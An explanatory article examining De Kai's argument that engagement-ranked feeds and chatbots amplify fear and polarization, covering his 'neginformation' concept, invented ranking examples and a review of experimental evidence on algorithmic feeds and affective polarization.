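# De Kai's view that recommendation algorithms driving polarization and manipulation are the urgent AI risk

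## Who De Kai is and what he claims

De Kai is a computer scientist who built one of the first translation services on the web and now writes and speaks mainly about the ethics of artificial intelligence. He argues that the AI systems choosing what people see on social media, in search and in chatbots already drive fear and division on a large scale. He considers that division a more urgent danger than machines turning on humanity, because AI also makes weapons easier to get. His surname is Wu, and he publishes research as Dekai Wu, but he goes by his given name professionally.

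De Kai earned his doctorate at Berkeley and joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 1992, the year after it opened. He is still a professor there. He also holds a post at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley and is an independent director of The Future Society, a think tank on AI ethics.

### From translation to feeds

In an interview for Strike Graph's *The AI Creator's Confession* (2025), De Kai said that in Hong Kong in the early 1990s, the small English-speaking class and the Chinese-speaking public could barely understand each other. He chose his field because he hoped that software that translated between the two groups would prevent the kind of misunderstanding that ends in war.

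Most language software of the time ran on rules that people wrote by hand. De Kai's program learned from examples in the transcripts of Hong Kong's Legislative Council, which exist in both English and Chinese. Wang (2012), in *Linguist Teaches Machines the Mysteries of Language*, explains that if the English words "government building" appear thousands of times in the same stretch of text as a certain Chinese phrase, the two probably mean the same thing. De Kai added a piece of mathematics called the inversion transduction grammar, which builds long phrases out of short translated pairs. At each step, the two parts either keep the same order in both languages or swap places in one of them. This restriction reduces the number of arrangements a program has to consider.

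HKUST describes the service De Kai put online in 1995 as the first public web translator and a predecessor of Google Translate. Publicity for his book has shortened this to the false claim that he built Google Translate. In 2011 the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body in his field, made him one of its 17 founding fellows.

De Kai had what he calls his "Oppenheimer moment" around 2015. He told Strike Graph that it was hard to realize that feeds, search engines and recommendation engines were using the techniques he had helped to pioneer, and that they were sorting people into camps that no longer understood each other. The techniques overlap in a general way, since both translation programs and feeds learn from past records to predict what is most probable. A translation program predicts which Chinese phrase matches an English one, and a feed predicts which post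 a person will click. He blames the divisiveness of feeds on how companies deploy these methods, not on the mathematics of word order.

By 2019 he was working on AI ethics, and Google appointed him to an unpaid eight-member council on the subject, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Thousands of employees protested against another member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her statements about transgender people. Google dissolved the council within two weeks. In *Raising AI*, De Kai (2025) presents the affair as an example of his thesis, arguing that employees, conservatives and LGBTQ families were all afraid and that AI-driven social media multiplied the fear.

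This is thin evidence. His one concrete example of misinformation is that the BBC called the council an independent oversight board, when it was neither independent nor in charge of oversight. Journalists made that error, and he does not show that a ranking algorithm contributed to it. The employees were objecting to a particular person's public statements, which they could have done without any algorithmic feed.

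### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each available item and uses the predictions to choose and order what the user sees. From the millions of posts on a platform, it first selects perhaps a thousand that might suit the user, such as posts from followed accounts or posts that similar people liked. A model then predicts how likely the user is to click, keep watching, reply to or share each one. These measurable responses are called engagement. The system adds the predictions into a single score for each post, giving each kind of response a weight that the company has chosen, then sorts the posts by score and shows the user the top of the list. It records what the user does next, and the model trains on those records to make later predictions.

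In an invented example, a platform gives a predicted reply five times the weight of a predicted click and has three posts to rank.

| Post (invented) | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's photo of a garden | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| A plain account of the town budget | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| An angry post about the other party's voters | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

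The angry post ranks first, even though the garden photo would get more clicks. Angry posts attract replies, many of them from people who disagree, and the formula gives critical replies the same weight as supportive ones. Nobody at the platform asked for anger, and the model doesn't need a concept of it. The ranking depends heavily on the weights. If the company counted only clicks, the garden photo would rank first, but the angry post overtakes it once a reply is worth more than half a click.

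De Kai applies the word "AI" to feeds, search engines and chatbots. A chatbot composes an answer instead of sorting posts, so evidence about feeds does not necessarily apply to chatbots.

It also matters which kind of polarization a feed is supposed to cause. Ideological polarization is the distance between groups' opinions on policies such as taxes or immigration. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other side. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their opponents from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). One kind can grow without the other. For example, voters of two parties might like each other much less than they did a decade ago, even though their views on taxes haven't changed.

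De Kai's argument is mostly about affective polarization. In the Strike Graph interview, he grants that the different sides may all have valid ideas, but he complains that they stop understanding one another and start to hate. An experiment in which a feed leaves policy opinions unchanged therefore does little to weaken his argument, while one in which it leaves people's feelings about their opponents unchanged would be a real problem for it.

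### How the argument developed

De Kai gave an early version of the argument in a talk at TEDxSanMiguelDeAllende in Mexico, and its title, *The biggest fear with AI is fear itself*, already contains the thesis. The talk is undated, but it took place in 2022 or 2023. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, published around the time of a London festival in September 2023, De Kai mentioned that he had just given it. Mexico News Daily's *TEDxSanMiguelDeAllende Returns to Hacienda La Casona* suggests 2022, because it announced the event's return in October 2026 after a four-year hiatus.

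De Kai's argument gave more weight to scarcity then. The chapter headings in Class Central's *The Biggest Fear with AI Is Fear Itself* include resource bounds and reducing resource scarcity, as well as fear and empathy. He also talked to The Innovator about universal basic income and moving away from winner-takes-all economics. He was already combining the danger of AI that amplifies fear with the danger of AI that arms individuals.

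In December 2023, shortly after a boardroom fight nearly broke up OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, De Kai wrote an essay for the New York Times, also available in The Salt Lake Tribune as *Should A.I. accelerate?*. He called the quarrel over speed versus safety a red herring and argued that the question that matters is which kinds of AI to speed up and which to slow down. He warned that manipulation threatened democracy, and did not mention drones or bioweapons. He also wrote that "the Oppenheimer moment is real," warning of the power AI was about to gain. He later used the phrase, in the 2025 interview, to describe a private shock he had experienced ten years before that interview.

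De Kai's book *Raising AI*, published in June 2025, returns to the subject of weapons. *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI*, an article adapted from the book, names the two dangers hyperpolarization, meaning extreme division driven by AI, and hyperweaponization, meaning wide access to weapons of mass destruction made possible by AI. He calls their convergence the most critical existential danger that AI poses. The book's central metaphor is that AI systems are children who copy the people around them. Scarcity now gets only a few passing remarks.

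In that year's talks and interviews, De Kai changed his emphasis more than his substantive claims. In the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for ‘parenting’ AI*, he compared AI to climate change, describing it as a change in the social conditions everyone lives under, and objected to treating it as a race between the United States and China. At Georgetown University on 15 October 2025, he focused on what feeds leave out. According to Georgetown University's *AI Pioneer De Kai Urges Humans to ‘Parent’ Artificial Intelligence Responsibly*, he told the audience that theirs was the last generation of humans that would get to parent AIs, because other AIs in the laboratories would raise the later ones.

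The public record for 2026 is mostly announcements. Speakers Connect, a speakers' agency, reports that the book has a paperback edition and that he has founded a new organisation, the Empathetic AI Institute. The San Francisco radio station KALW advertised a conversation with him about raising AI, part of its live event series *The Bay Agenda*. The themes are those of the book, and there is no sign in either notice that he has changed his ranking of the dangers.

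### The argument, premise by premise

De Kai writes for a general audience and does not number his steps. Put in order, they are these.

1. **AIs already choose what people see.** This is the firmest part of the case. Anyone who opens a large social media app gets a selection that software has made. De Kai adds that a system which decides what appears thereby decides what does not, and for that reason he calls it an algorithmic censor.

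2. **These AIs learn human fear and amplify it.** De Kai writes that they reflect people's fear "exponentially back into society". The invented feed above shows how this could happen without anyone intending it, but it does not show how much it happens, and "exponentially" here is emphasis, with no measured rate behind it. He also needs fear to be unusually powerful, and he ranks it above anger, with hope and love lower still. The endnote for this, which appears in De Kai's *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, is to a university news item about whether fear or hope better motivates people who worry about their bodies to get fit. That is a long way from politics.

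3. **Fear turns into hatred and dehumanization.** At Georgetown he described a slide. People fear groups they know nothing about, and fear tends to become anger and hatred, then demonization, then dehumanization. "Tends to" is the important phrase, because many people fear a group without ever reaching the last stage. What he needs is for feeds to push noticeably more people down the slope than would have gone anyway.

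4. **AI also puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups.** His examples are drones made from commodity parts, as in Ukraine and Myanmar, and genetically engineered pathogens. They differ a great deal. A cheap drone kills a few people, and it takes a large fleet to earn the name of a weapon of mass destruction, whereas a single pathogen could spread by itself. He is also inconsistent about timing. In the preface to the book the mass proliferation of bioweapons comes "tomorrow"; in the adapted article, AI has already made them "a living room technology". Among the works he cites is a 2024 red-team study by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the research organisation RAND. They found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with the help of a language model and plans that teams made with the internet alone. The models they tested are now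 several generations old, so the result is poor reassurance about 2026, but it does not support the claim he attaches it to.

5. **So humanity may destroy itself before machines get the chance.** He put the inference to The Innovator as a question: if every human, criminals and terrorists included, can potentially get such weapons, what are the chances that not one of them would launch out of fear?

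Suppose *N* people have access to such a weapon, and each independently has a chance *p* of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With invented numbers, if each person's chance is one in a million, the chance that someone uses the weapon in a given year is about 1 per cent for ten thousand people and about 63 per cent for a million. If fear then triples each person's chance, the figure for a million people rises to about 95 per cent.

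Written this way, the argument makes it clear why De Kai treats the two trends as one danger. Hyperweaponization raises *N*, hyperpolarization raises *p*, and for small risks the result depends on the product of the two. The argument also has two weaknesses. De Kai has no estimate of either number, and somebody using a terrible weapon would not destroy humanity unless the weapon spread out of control, as a pathogen might, or the attack set off a much larger war.

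### What he sets aside

De Kai worries about AI weapons as well as social media. In the Strike Graph interview, he listed self-targeting drones and AI-guided hypersonic missiles among the things that make hatred too dangerous to tolerate, and he called AI-assisted bioweapons the scariest of all. The weapons frighten him because they will be in the hands of people whose social media feeds have made them fear each other.

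De Kai sets aside the machine overlord of the films, an AI that decides by itself to get rid of humanity. Researchers have a more sober version of that worry, called loss of control, in which capable AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and nobody can correct or stop them any longer. De Kai writes that AI overlords are not what we need to worry about "so much as" a polarized and heavily armed humanity. His claim is about which danger comes first, so it would hold even if the other danger is real. At a conference of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, he took part in a debate on where humanity goes as machines more capable than people arrive, and argued for merging with them.

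### Eight hundred billion AIs

De Kai often conveys how large the influence already is by estimating the number of AIs. He told Strike Graph that there are 8 billion people, each with at least a hundred AIs around them, which makes 800 billion AIs that are "also members of society". The publisher's description of the book gives the figure more cautiously, as "perhaps 800 billion".

Neither factor is a reliable count. More than two billion people do not use the internet, so no YouTube AI or Netflix AI is watching them. The figure of a hundred per person is a guess based on the number of apps and services on a phone. De Kai names about eight and says the list goes on.

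The larger difficulty with De Kai's figure of 800 billion AIs is deciding what counts as one AI. A big platform normally runs one shared model, or a handful, and feeds in a record of what each user has clicked and watched. Two people get different feeds because their records differ. Chatbots work in much the same way, with one model serving millions of conversations and, in some products, a store of notes about each user. Counting trained models would give a number many orders of magnitude below 800 billion. Getting anywhere near that figure requires counting every pairing of a person with a service, which is a fair measure of how often people encounter AI but a misleading count of AIs.

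How we count the AIs affects the argument as well as the total. The image of a hundred attentive children in every pocket suggests that each user shapes their own. That is partly true, since a person's clicks change their own feed. But on a service with a billion users, those clicks are a tiny part of what the shared model learns from. The company that owns the model can reorder the feed for all billion people at once by changing the weight on replies. If we count shared models, there are far fewer AIs than De Kai says, and each is far more powerful. This strengthens his premise about influence but weakens the picture of billions of parents.

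## How he says algorithms mislead people

In chapters 12 and 13 of *Raising AI* and in his 2025 TEDxKlagenfurt talk, *How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy*, De Kai describes how AIs come to amplify fear. He says they favour whatever provokes people, show them what they already believe, hide the rest, and spread true statements that leave out the important part.

### Provocation

De Kai's main example is Caolan Robertson, a young video maker whom the conspiracy outlet InfoWars and similar organisations hired to make films that YouTube would promote. Such videos led a viewer named Caleb into the QAnon conspiracy theory, and deradicalization workers got him out five years later. De Kai describes Robertson's job as social engineering aimed at software. Much as a con artist learns what people respond to, Robertson learned that YouTube's system promoted controversial videos over balanced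 ones. De Kai calls this attention-seeking behaviour. It comes from training the system on engagement, which companies want because attention brings in advertising money.

Robertson described his methods in The Irish Times' *An Irish former alt-right YouTuber explains his methods*. In 2018 he helped make a video in which the far-right activist Tommy Robinson punches a man outside a railway station in Rome. The title and thumbnail presented Robinson as the victim, but the raw footage shows he was the aggressor and had already shoved the man into an oncoming car. The video got more than 2.8 million views. At a women's march in London, Robertson and the Canadian activist Lauren Southern asked one woman after another, "Women's rights or Islam?" Most gave confused or polite answers, so the pair made the question more pointed until the crowd got angry. Southern says that she wanted people to notice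 a contradiction in their views, and that any media company uses the same techniques.

The case is good evidence that recommendations influence the people who make videos. Robertson says that seeing what YouTube recommended "meant that we did more and more extreme videos." A feed can therefore change public debate without changing any viewer's mind, by changing which videos are worth making.

It is weaker evidence about viewers. In 2018, at the height of Southern's popularity, at least 30 per cent of her views followed an automatic recommendation. That is a large share, but most of her views could still have come through searches, links and other routes. Right-wing British tabloids also helped her reach an audience by running stories about the Rome video.

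Caleb is very probably Caleb Cain, the subject of a New York Times profile that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Cain gave the reporter a log of more than 12,000 videos he had watched, and the reporter concluded only that YouTube "may have played a role" in steering him to the far right. Nobody can tell from the log what Cain would have watched with a different feed.

### Agreement

De Kai also thinks these systems learn to pick items that match users' existing views, because companies don't want people to dismiss what they're shown. He compares this to courtesy bias, the habit of telling people what we think they want to hear. The result is what the writer Eli Pariser named a filter bubble, a personalized selection that keeps other views out.

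De Kai treats provocation and conformity as parts of the same problem, but they can have opposite effects on what people see from their opponents. A system designed to attract attention would likely show people more hostile material about their opponents, including their opponents' most infuriating posts, but it would likely show them less from their opponents altogether if it were designed to keep users from dismissing what they see.

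Under the earlier invented formula, in which a reply counts five times as much as a click, these two posts score almost the same:

| Post (invented) | Click | Reply | Hide | Score ignoring hides | Score minus ten times hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your own side attacks the other party | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| The other party attacks your side | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

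If the platform ignores the chance that a user will hide a post, both attacks rank high and the user often sees the other party at its worst. If it heavily penalizes posts the user is likely to hide, the opponents' post disappears and the user hears about the opponents only from people who dislike them. The attack from the user's own side ranks high under both formulas.

Showing people more posts from the other side should help if feeds do harm by isolating them, but those posts may be causing the harm if the problem is provocation. De Kai's description doesn't establish which effect is stronger on real platforms, and only experiments can.

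### The algorithmic censor

De Kai calls any AI that chooses what people see an algorithmic censor. He says he doesn't mean this as a moral judgment, since nobody could review the whole internet and people have to delegate the job. He worries that users can't tell what is missing. Someone can judge a bad article after reading it, but has no way to judge a better one that never appeared.

The definition is broad enough to cover librarians, newspaper editors and arguably a chronological feed, which leaves out every account the user doesn't follow. In ordinary speech, a censor also stops people from finding things, but anyone who searches for a post ranked five-thousandth can usually still find it. So calling feeds censors doesn't show that they do harm, though it does raise the good question of what rule a system should use when it leaves things out.

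De Kai puts that question to people with an exercise in which someone searches for "climate change is a hoax perpetrated by the Chinese." He asks whether all 100 results should support the claim, and nearly everyone says no and wants some balance. He then asks what the split should be between results that confirm what the searcher already believes and results that don't, such as 50/50, 80/20 or 30/70. People freeze, and when he presses them, their answers vary widely and form a bell curve. When he changes the search to "the Earth is flat", and then to claims that the Holocaust or the Nanjing Massacre never happened, many people want to change their number.

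The exercise shows that no fixed ratio can be right for every search. De Kai prefers criteria such as empirical verifiability, statistical significance, logical consistency, stated assumptions, expert consensus and the presence of crucial context. He wants companies to publish the criteria they use instead of protecting them as trade secrets.

These criteria work well for factual searches but less well for social media feeds, where much of the material is jokes, family photos and complaints that are neither true nor false. They can also conflict, as when a sound new study contradicts the expert consensus. The criteria also require that nothing crucial be missing, but someone still has to decide what is crucial, and that is most of the difficulty.

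De Kai extends the argument to chatbots, which he calls generative censors. He sees a chatbot as a summarizer that remixes a tiny part of its training data and leaves out the rest. A page of search results shows the user that there are several sources, while a chatbot may give a single fluent answer with no sign of what is missing. The comparison is loose, because a language model doesn't select from stored documents. Training blends them into the model's numerical weights, so an auditor has no list of rejected documents to inspect, and omissions are harder to detect than De Kai's picture implies. However, a user can ask a chatbot what the other side would say, which most feeds don't allow.

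In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, the legal scholars Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use the term "careless speech" for confident, plausible answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references and biased information. Like De Kai, they are concerned with unintended harm that builds up slowly, and they argue that the law should require providers to reduce it. A duty that covered only accuracy would miss the case De Kai cares about most, an answer in which every sentence is true but the main point is left out.

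### Neginformation

In the Klagenfurt talk, De Kai asks the audience to imagine a video of a dozen people beating and kicking two others. Most viewers sympathize with the two. He then describes the preceding 20 seconds, in which the two fired guns at an unarmed crowd that had been trying to hide. Every frame of the short clip is real, but anyone who sees only that clip is wrong about who attacked whom.

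Researchers usually sort misleading material into three types, following Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, who popularized the term "information disorder" in 2017. Misinformation is false material shared without meaning harm, disinformation is false material shared to do harm, and malinformation is genuine material shared to do harm. De Kai points out that falsehood and malice are independent, so there should be four combinations. He draws them as a grid and calls the missing one, genuine material shared without meaning harm, neginformation.

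| | Spread with malice | Spread through negligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Outright falsehood** | Disinformation | Misinformation |
| **Partial truth that omits crucial context** | Malinformation | Neginformation |

The beating video can fit any of the four cells. If someone who has the whole recording cuts the first 20 seconds to make the crowd look guilty, the clip is malinformation. If De Kai's imaginary Uncle Mike believes the clip and shares it, it becomes neginformation. If Mike adds a caption saying that the two victims were unarmed, he is spreading misinformation. The same caption is disinformation if the editor writes it knowing it is false. Robertson's Rome video combined a deceptive edit with a false title, and some of the people who shared it presumably believed it.

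De Kai argues that the usual defences miss Uncle Mike. A fact-checker finds no false statement in his post, and a team hunting for bad actors finds only Mike. Viewers fill in the missing context with their own prejudices. Those who dislike the crowd take the beating as proof of what such people are like, while those who dislike the two on the ground look harder for something that might justify it. A recommender system trained on engagement will favour the short clip if it gets more replies than the long one.

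De Kai uses "neginformation" in two senses. In chapter 12 it is a partial truth that people spread carelessly, while in chapter 13 it is the "crucial context that AI algorithms have hidden from us." A person, not a ranking system, cut the beating video, but the system is partly responsible if the full recording is also on the platform and the system never shows it. "Negligence" is also a harsh word for Mike, who had no reason to suspect that 20 seconds were missing.

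His account of malinformation has also shifted. The book correctly quotes Wardle and Derakhshan's definition of it as genuine information that people share to cause harm, often by making private material public. In the talk, he defines it as truths or partial truths that people share to cause harm, "often by selectively omitting crucial context." Wardle, in *The Age of Information Disorder*, gives revenge porn and the leak of Hillary Clinton's emails as examples. A leaked email can be complete, accurate and harmful, but it doesn't fit anywhere in De Kai's grid. The change is smaller than it looks, because the original diagram also lists deliberate changes to the context of genuine content.

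Wardle's work also covers part of the gap De Kai says he found. He blames the gap on the "rule of threes", a bias that makes people trust lists of three, but Wardle also published a list of seven types in 2017. One of them, misleading content, covers cropped photos and partial quotations. Another, false context, covers genuine images that people reshare as new, and she says she sees this type most. She counts sharing an old photo in good faith as misinformation.

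Wardle (2023), in *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, goes further and calls her own three-part scheme "overly simple." She describes "Lynda", a composite of people she follows online, who reads vaccine studies and package inserts and posts true snippets without the wider context. Lynda is a hard case for De Kai because she is neither malicious nor negligent; she works diligently and sincerely believes she is warning people. Wardle concludes that researchers should study the larger stories that posts support, since people are rarely swayed by one post. De Kai has given a useful name to something specialists already knew about, but his grid still sorts posts one at a time.

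### Evidence from vaccine posts

The best evidence for De Kai's idea comes from Allen, Watts and Rand's *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), a study of how much different kinds of posts reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They reasoned that a post's impact depends on both how persuasive it is and how many people see it.

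In experiments with 18,725 participants in total, researchers measured how headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They tested 130 vaccine stories and had other people rate the headlines on qualities such as plausibility, according to CIDRAP's news report *Study*. They used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook from January to March 2021, then weighted each prediction by the number of views.

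| | Posts that fact-checkers flagged as false | Vaccine-sceptical posts that nobody flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million (0.3% of 2.7 billion) | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of a single view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions, per US user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged posts did about 46 times as much damage as the flagged ones. One Chicago Tribune story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine, reached more than 50 million users and got over six times as many views as all the flagged posts together. The death was real, but the headline didn't mention that such cases were rare or that nobody had shown the vaccine was responsible.

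This strongly supports De Kai's claim that checking for falsehoods misses most of the harm, at least on this subject. It is also evidence against his claim that partial truths mislead people more than outright lies do, because the flagged posts were more persuasive per view. The unflagged posts had more effect overall because far more people saw them.

The estimates are also limited because they concern people's intentions, not actual vaccinations, and extrapolate from survey responses to a whole country. Facebook's ranking may have helped the Tribune story spread, but the study didn't compare different rankings, so it doesn't show how much. A large newspaper wrote the headline, so the example only partly fits De Kai's picture of careless uncles.

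### How much neginformation is there?

De Kai told the Klagenfurt audience that the volume of neginformation "far outstrips the other types," but he offers no measurement. The vaccine figures are consistent with his claim, though they cover only three months of one subject on one platform. Zeng and Brennen (2023) argue in *Misinformation* that measuring the scale of misinformation requires an agreed definition, and a general count of neginformation would need one too. Every headline omits something, so a definition that included any omission would cover nearly everything. A narrower one would require someone to decide which omissions are serious.

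Experts disagree about where it goes. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told the Pulitzer Center that he doesn't find it useful to call the Tribune story misinformation. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accuses De Kai of neginformation for writing in *Raising AI*, without a source, that Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos had "begged for regulation." According to the essay, Zuckerberg had asked for simpler European rules that would make it easier to train AI on users' data, and Bezos had openly opposed regulation. If that is right, the claim is a partial truth about Zuckerberg and false about Bezos.

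De Kai can't support his claim that true but misleading material is "by far" the most dangerous kind of information disorder, because that ranking depends on how much of it there is, which nobody has measured. His claims that it does serious harm and that fact-checking mostly misses it don't depend on volume.

### Do people dig in their heels?

De Kai lists many cognitive biases that partial truths exploit. One of them, which psychologists call the backfire effect, is in serious doubt. He says that people who have seen a misleading partial truth will react to contrary evidence "by digging in our heels even more deeply." The idea became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe it had them.

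Later researchers have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized issues, where the effect seemed most likely, and found no backfire. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) wrote that other researchers and the media had exaggerated how general his own finding was, and that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

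In the newest test, *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026), Wack, Allan and colleagues showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, some with fact-checks, and questioned them again after the Games. Belief in the false claims differed by only 0.048 standard deviations, which is no evidence of backfire. However, people who had seen the fact-checks were slightly more likely (by 0.125 standard deviations) to think that the general public would believe the debunked claims. That could matter to De Kai, because people who think their fellow citizens are gullible have a reason to distrust them.

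There may be exceptions. Wack and colleagues cite earlier work in which fact-checks from political opponents were more likely to backfire. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) found no backfire in two experiments but mixed results in a third that gave people reasons to distrust the correction.

De Kai can argue that a misleading clip does lasting damage without relying on the backfire effect, because a weaker finding, the continued influence effect, is well established. People continue to rely partly on false information after they read a correction. However, this finding doesn't support his suggestion that showing people the truth makes things worse.

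A partial truth may even be easier to correct than a lie. One explanation for why misinformation keeps influencing people after it is corrected is that a denial leaves the event unexplained. In one of the invented news reports that Prike and colleagues used, a club chairman says that a footballer's absence was not due to a failed drug test, but readers still don't know why he isn't playing. The missing 20 seconds of De Kai's video would give viewers a new explanation for what they saw, so they should work better than a denial alone, although these experiments didn't test that. Getting the full recording to the people who saw the clip is harder than correcting their impression once they see it.

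## Whether feeds and chatbots polarize people

De Kai's argument that feeds learn to promote hostility depends on hostile posts getting a lot of engagement, and there is good evidence that they do. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing political side were especially effective at drawing comments and reactions, above all Facebook's "angry" reaction. Facebook had announced that it would give more weight to comments and reactions to bring people closer together.

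Researchers who think ranking has little effect can accept all of this, but reply that users choose whom to follow, that most of what people see in a feed is not political, and that parties and news media were dividing people long before feeds existed. In the United States, the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other one on a 100-point feeling thermometer has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. Nobody had a ranked feed for roughly the first half of that time. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess, a Princeton political scientist who worked on the largest experiments, concludes in its introduction that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization."

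The disagreement is therefore about how much algorithmic ranking makes people feel colder toward their opponents. Both sides can agree that feeds contain hostility.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

In February 2023, researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all of the tweets in random order. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that the algorithm's picks expressed more hostility toward the reader's opponents than the newest tweets did, by 0.24 standard deviations (the typical spread of the ratings). The picks also made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

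De Kai believes fear has more power over people than anger does, but Twitter's ranking increased anger about twice as much as it increased anxiety (0.47 versus 0.23). Among political tweets, anger increased by 0.75.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. That supports De Kai's complaint that engagement is a poor guide to what people value.

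A drawback of asking people what they want is that it can filter out the other side. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by users' stated preferences, hostility fell, but almost entirely because tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side dropped out. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The same thing happened in the earlier invented example, when the platform penalized posts that users were likely to hide.

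The ratings came straight after each tweet, so they can't tell us whether anyone still felt colder a week later.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

To measure lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds and question them afterwards. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with a browser extension in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the work in 2025. The extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

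The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added hostile posts from their own side for others. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

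One group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts and the other only 23 per cent more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of posts, the cut should have changed feelings about four times as much as the increase did. Perhaps a few extra hostile posts cause most of the harm, or perhaps the estimates are too rough to compare.

The experiment also complicates De Kai's account of why feeds become hostile. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. On that evidence, a system trained on engagement would promote political posts in general, including hostile ones.

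The largest test of this kind is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, led by Jonathan Stray of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its researchers assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*). Most of the alternatives came from a competition among researchers. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

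Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, roughly the amount it had grown in the United States over two and a half years. On the team's main index, which also covered how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party, the change was only 0.027 standard deviations. The gap narrowed partly because people rated their own party less warmly.

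The study probably underestimated how large the effect would be in practice. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. The writers and politicians who produce the posts also had no reason to change their behaviour for a few thousand participants.

De Kai describes a progression from fear to hatred to dehumanization. Stray and colleagues found that a gentler feed made people feel slightly warmer toward the other side, with no detectable change in the later stages of that progression. They found no significant change in empathy for the other side or in support for partisan violence. However, De Kai's argument about weapons depends on the few people who might use one, and a survey average provides very little information about them.

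The study also gives some reason to doubt that platforms need hostility to hold attention. With the new rankings, participants spent about 20 seconds less per day on Facebook but about 20 seconds more on X. However, they reported slightly worse experiences overall, mostly in the groups that got added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

### Turning the algorithm off and on

A simpler test is to replace the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election and reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). Ingram, a media writer, puts the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political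 and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After up to three months, their feelings about the other party and their political attitudes had not detectably changed.

Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues challenged the study in 2024. In early November 2020, while the study was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed to demote untrustworthy election news. The team estimated that these changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent, Courthouse News reported. For part of the experiment, the comparison group was therefore using an algorithm that demoted untrustworthy news more than usual. *Science* published the objection with a reply from Guess and colleagues, according to UMass Amherst (2024). UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) raised the same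 objection to newer research on that period.

The objection is strong for the study's treatment of misinformation but weaker for polarization, because the emergency changes targeted unreliable news sources, and reliable sources can still make people angry. A later experiment on X, run without the company's involvement, also found that turning the algorithm off did not change people's feelings about the political parties.

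*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their hostility toward the other party did not change. Moving people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed changed none of these things.

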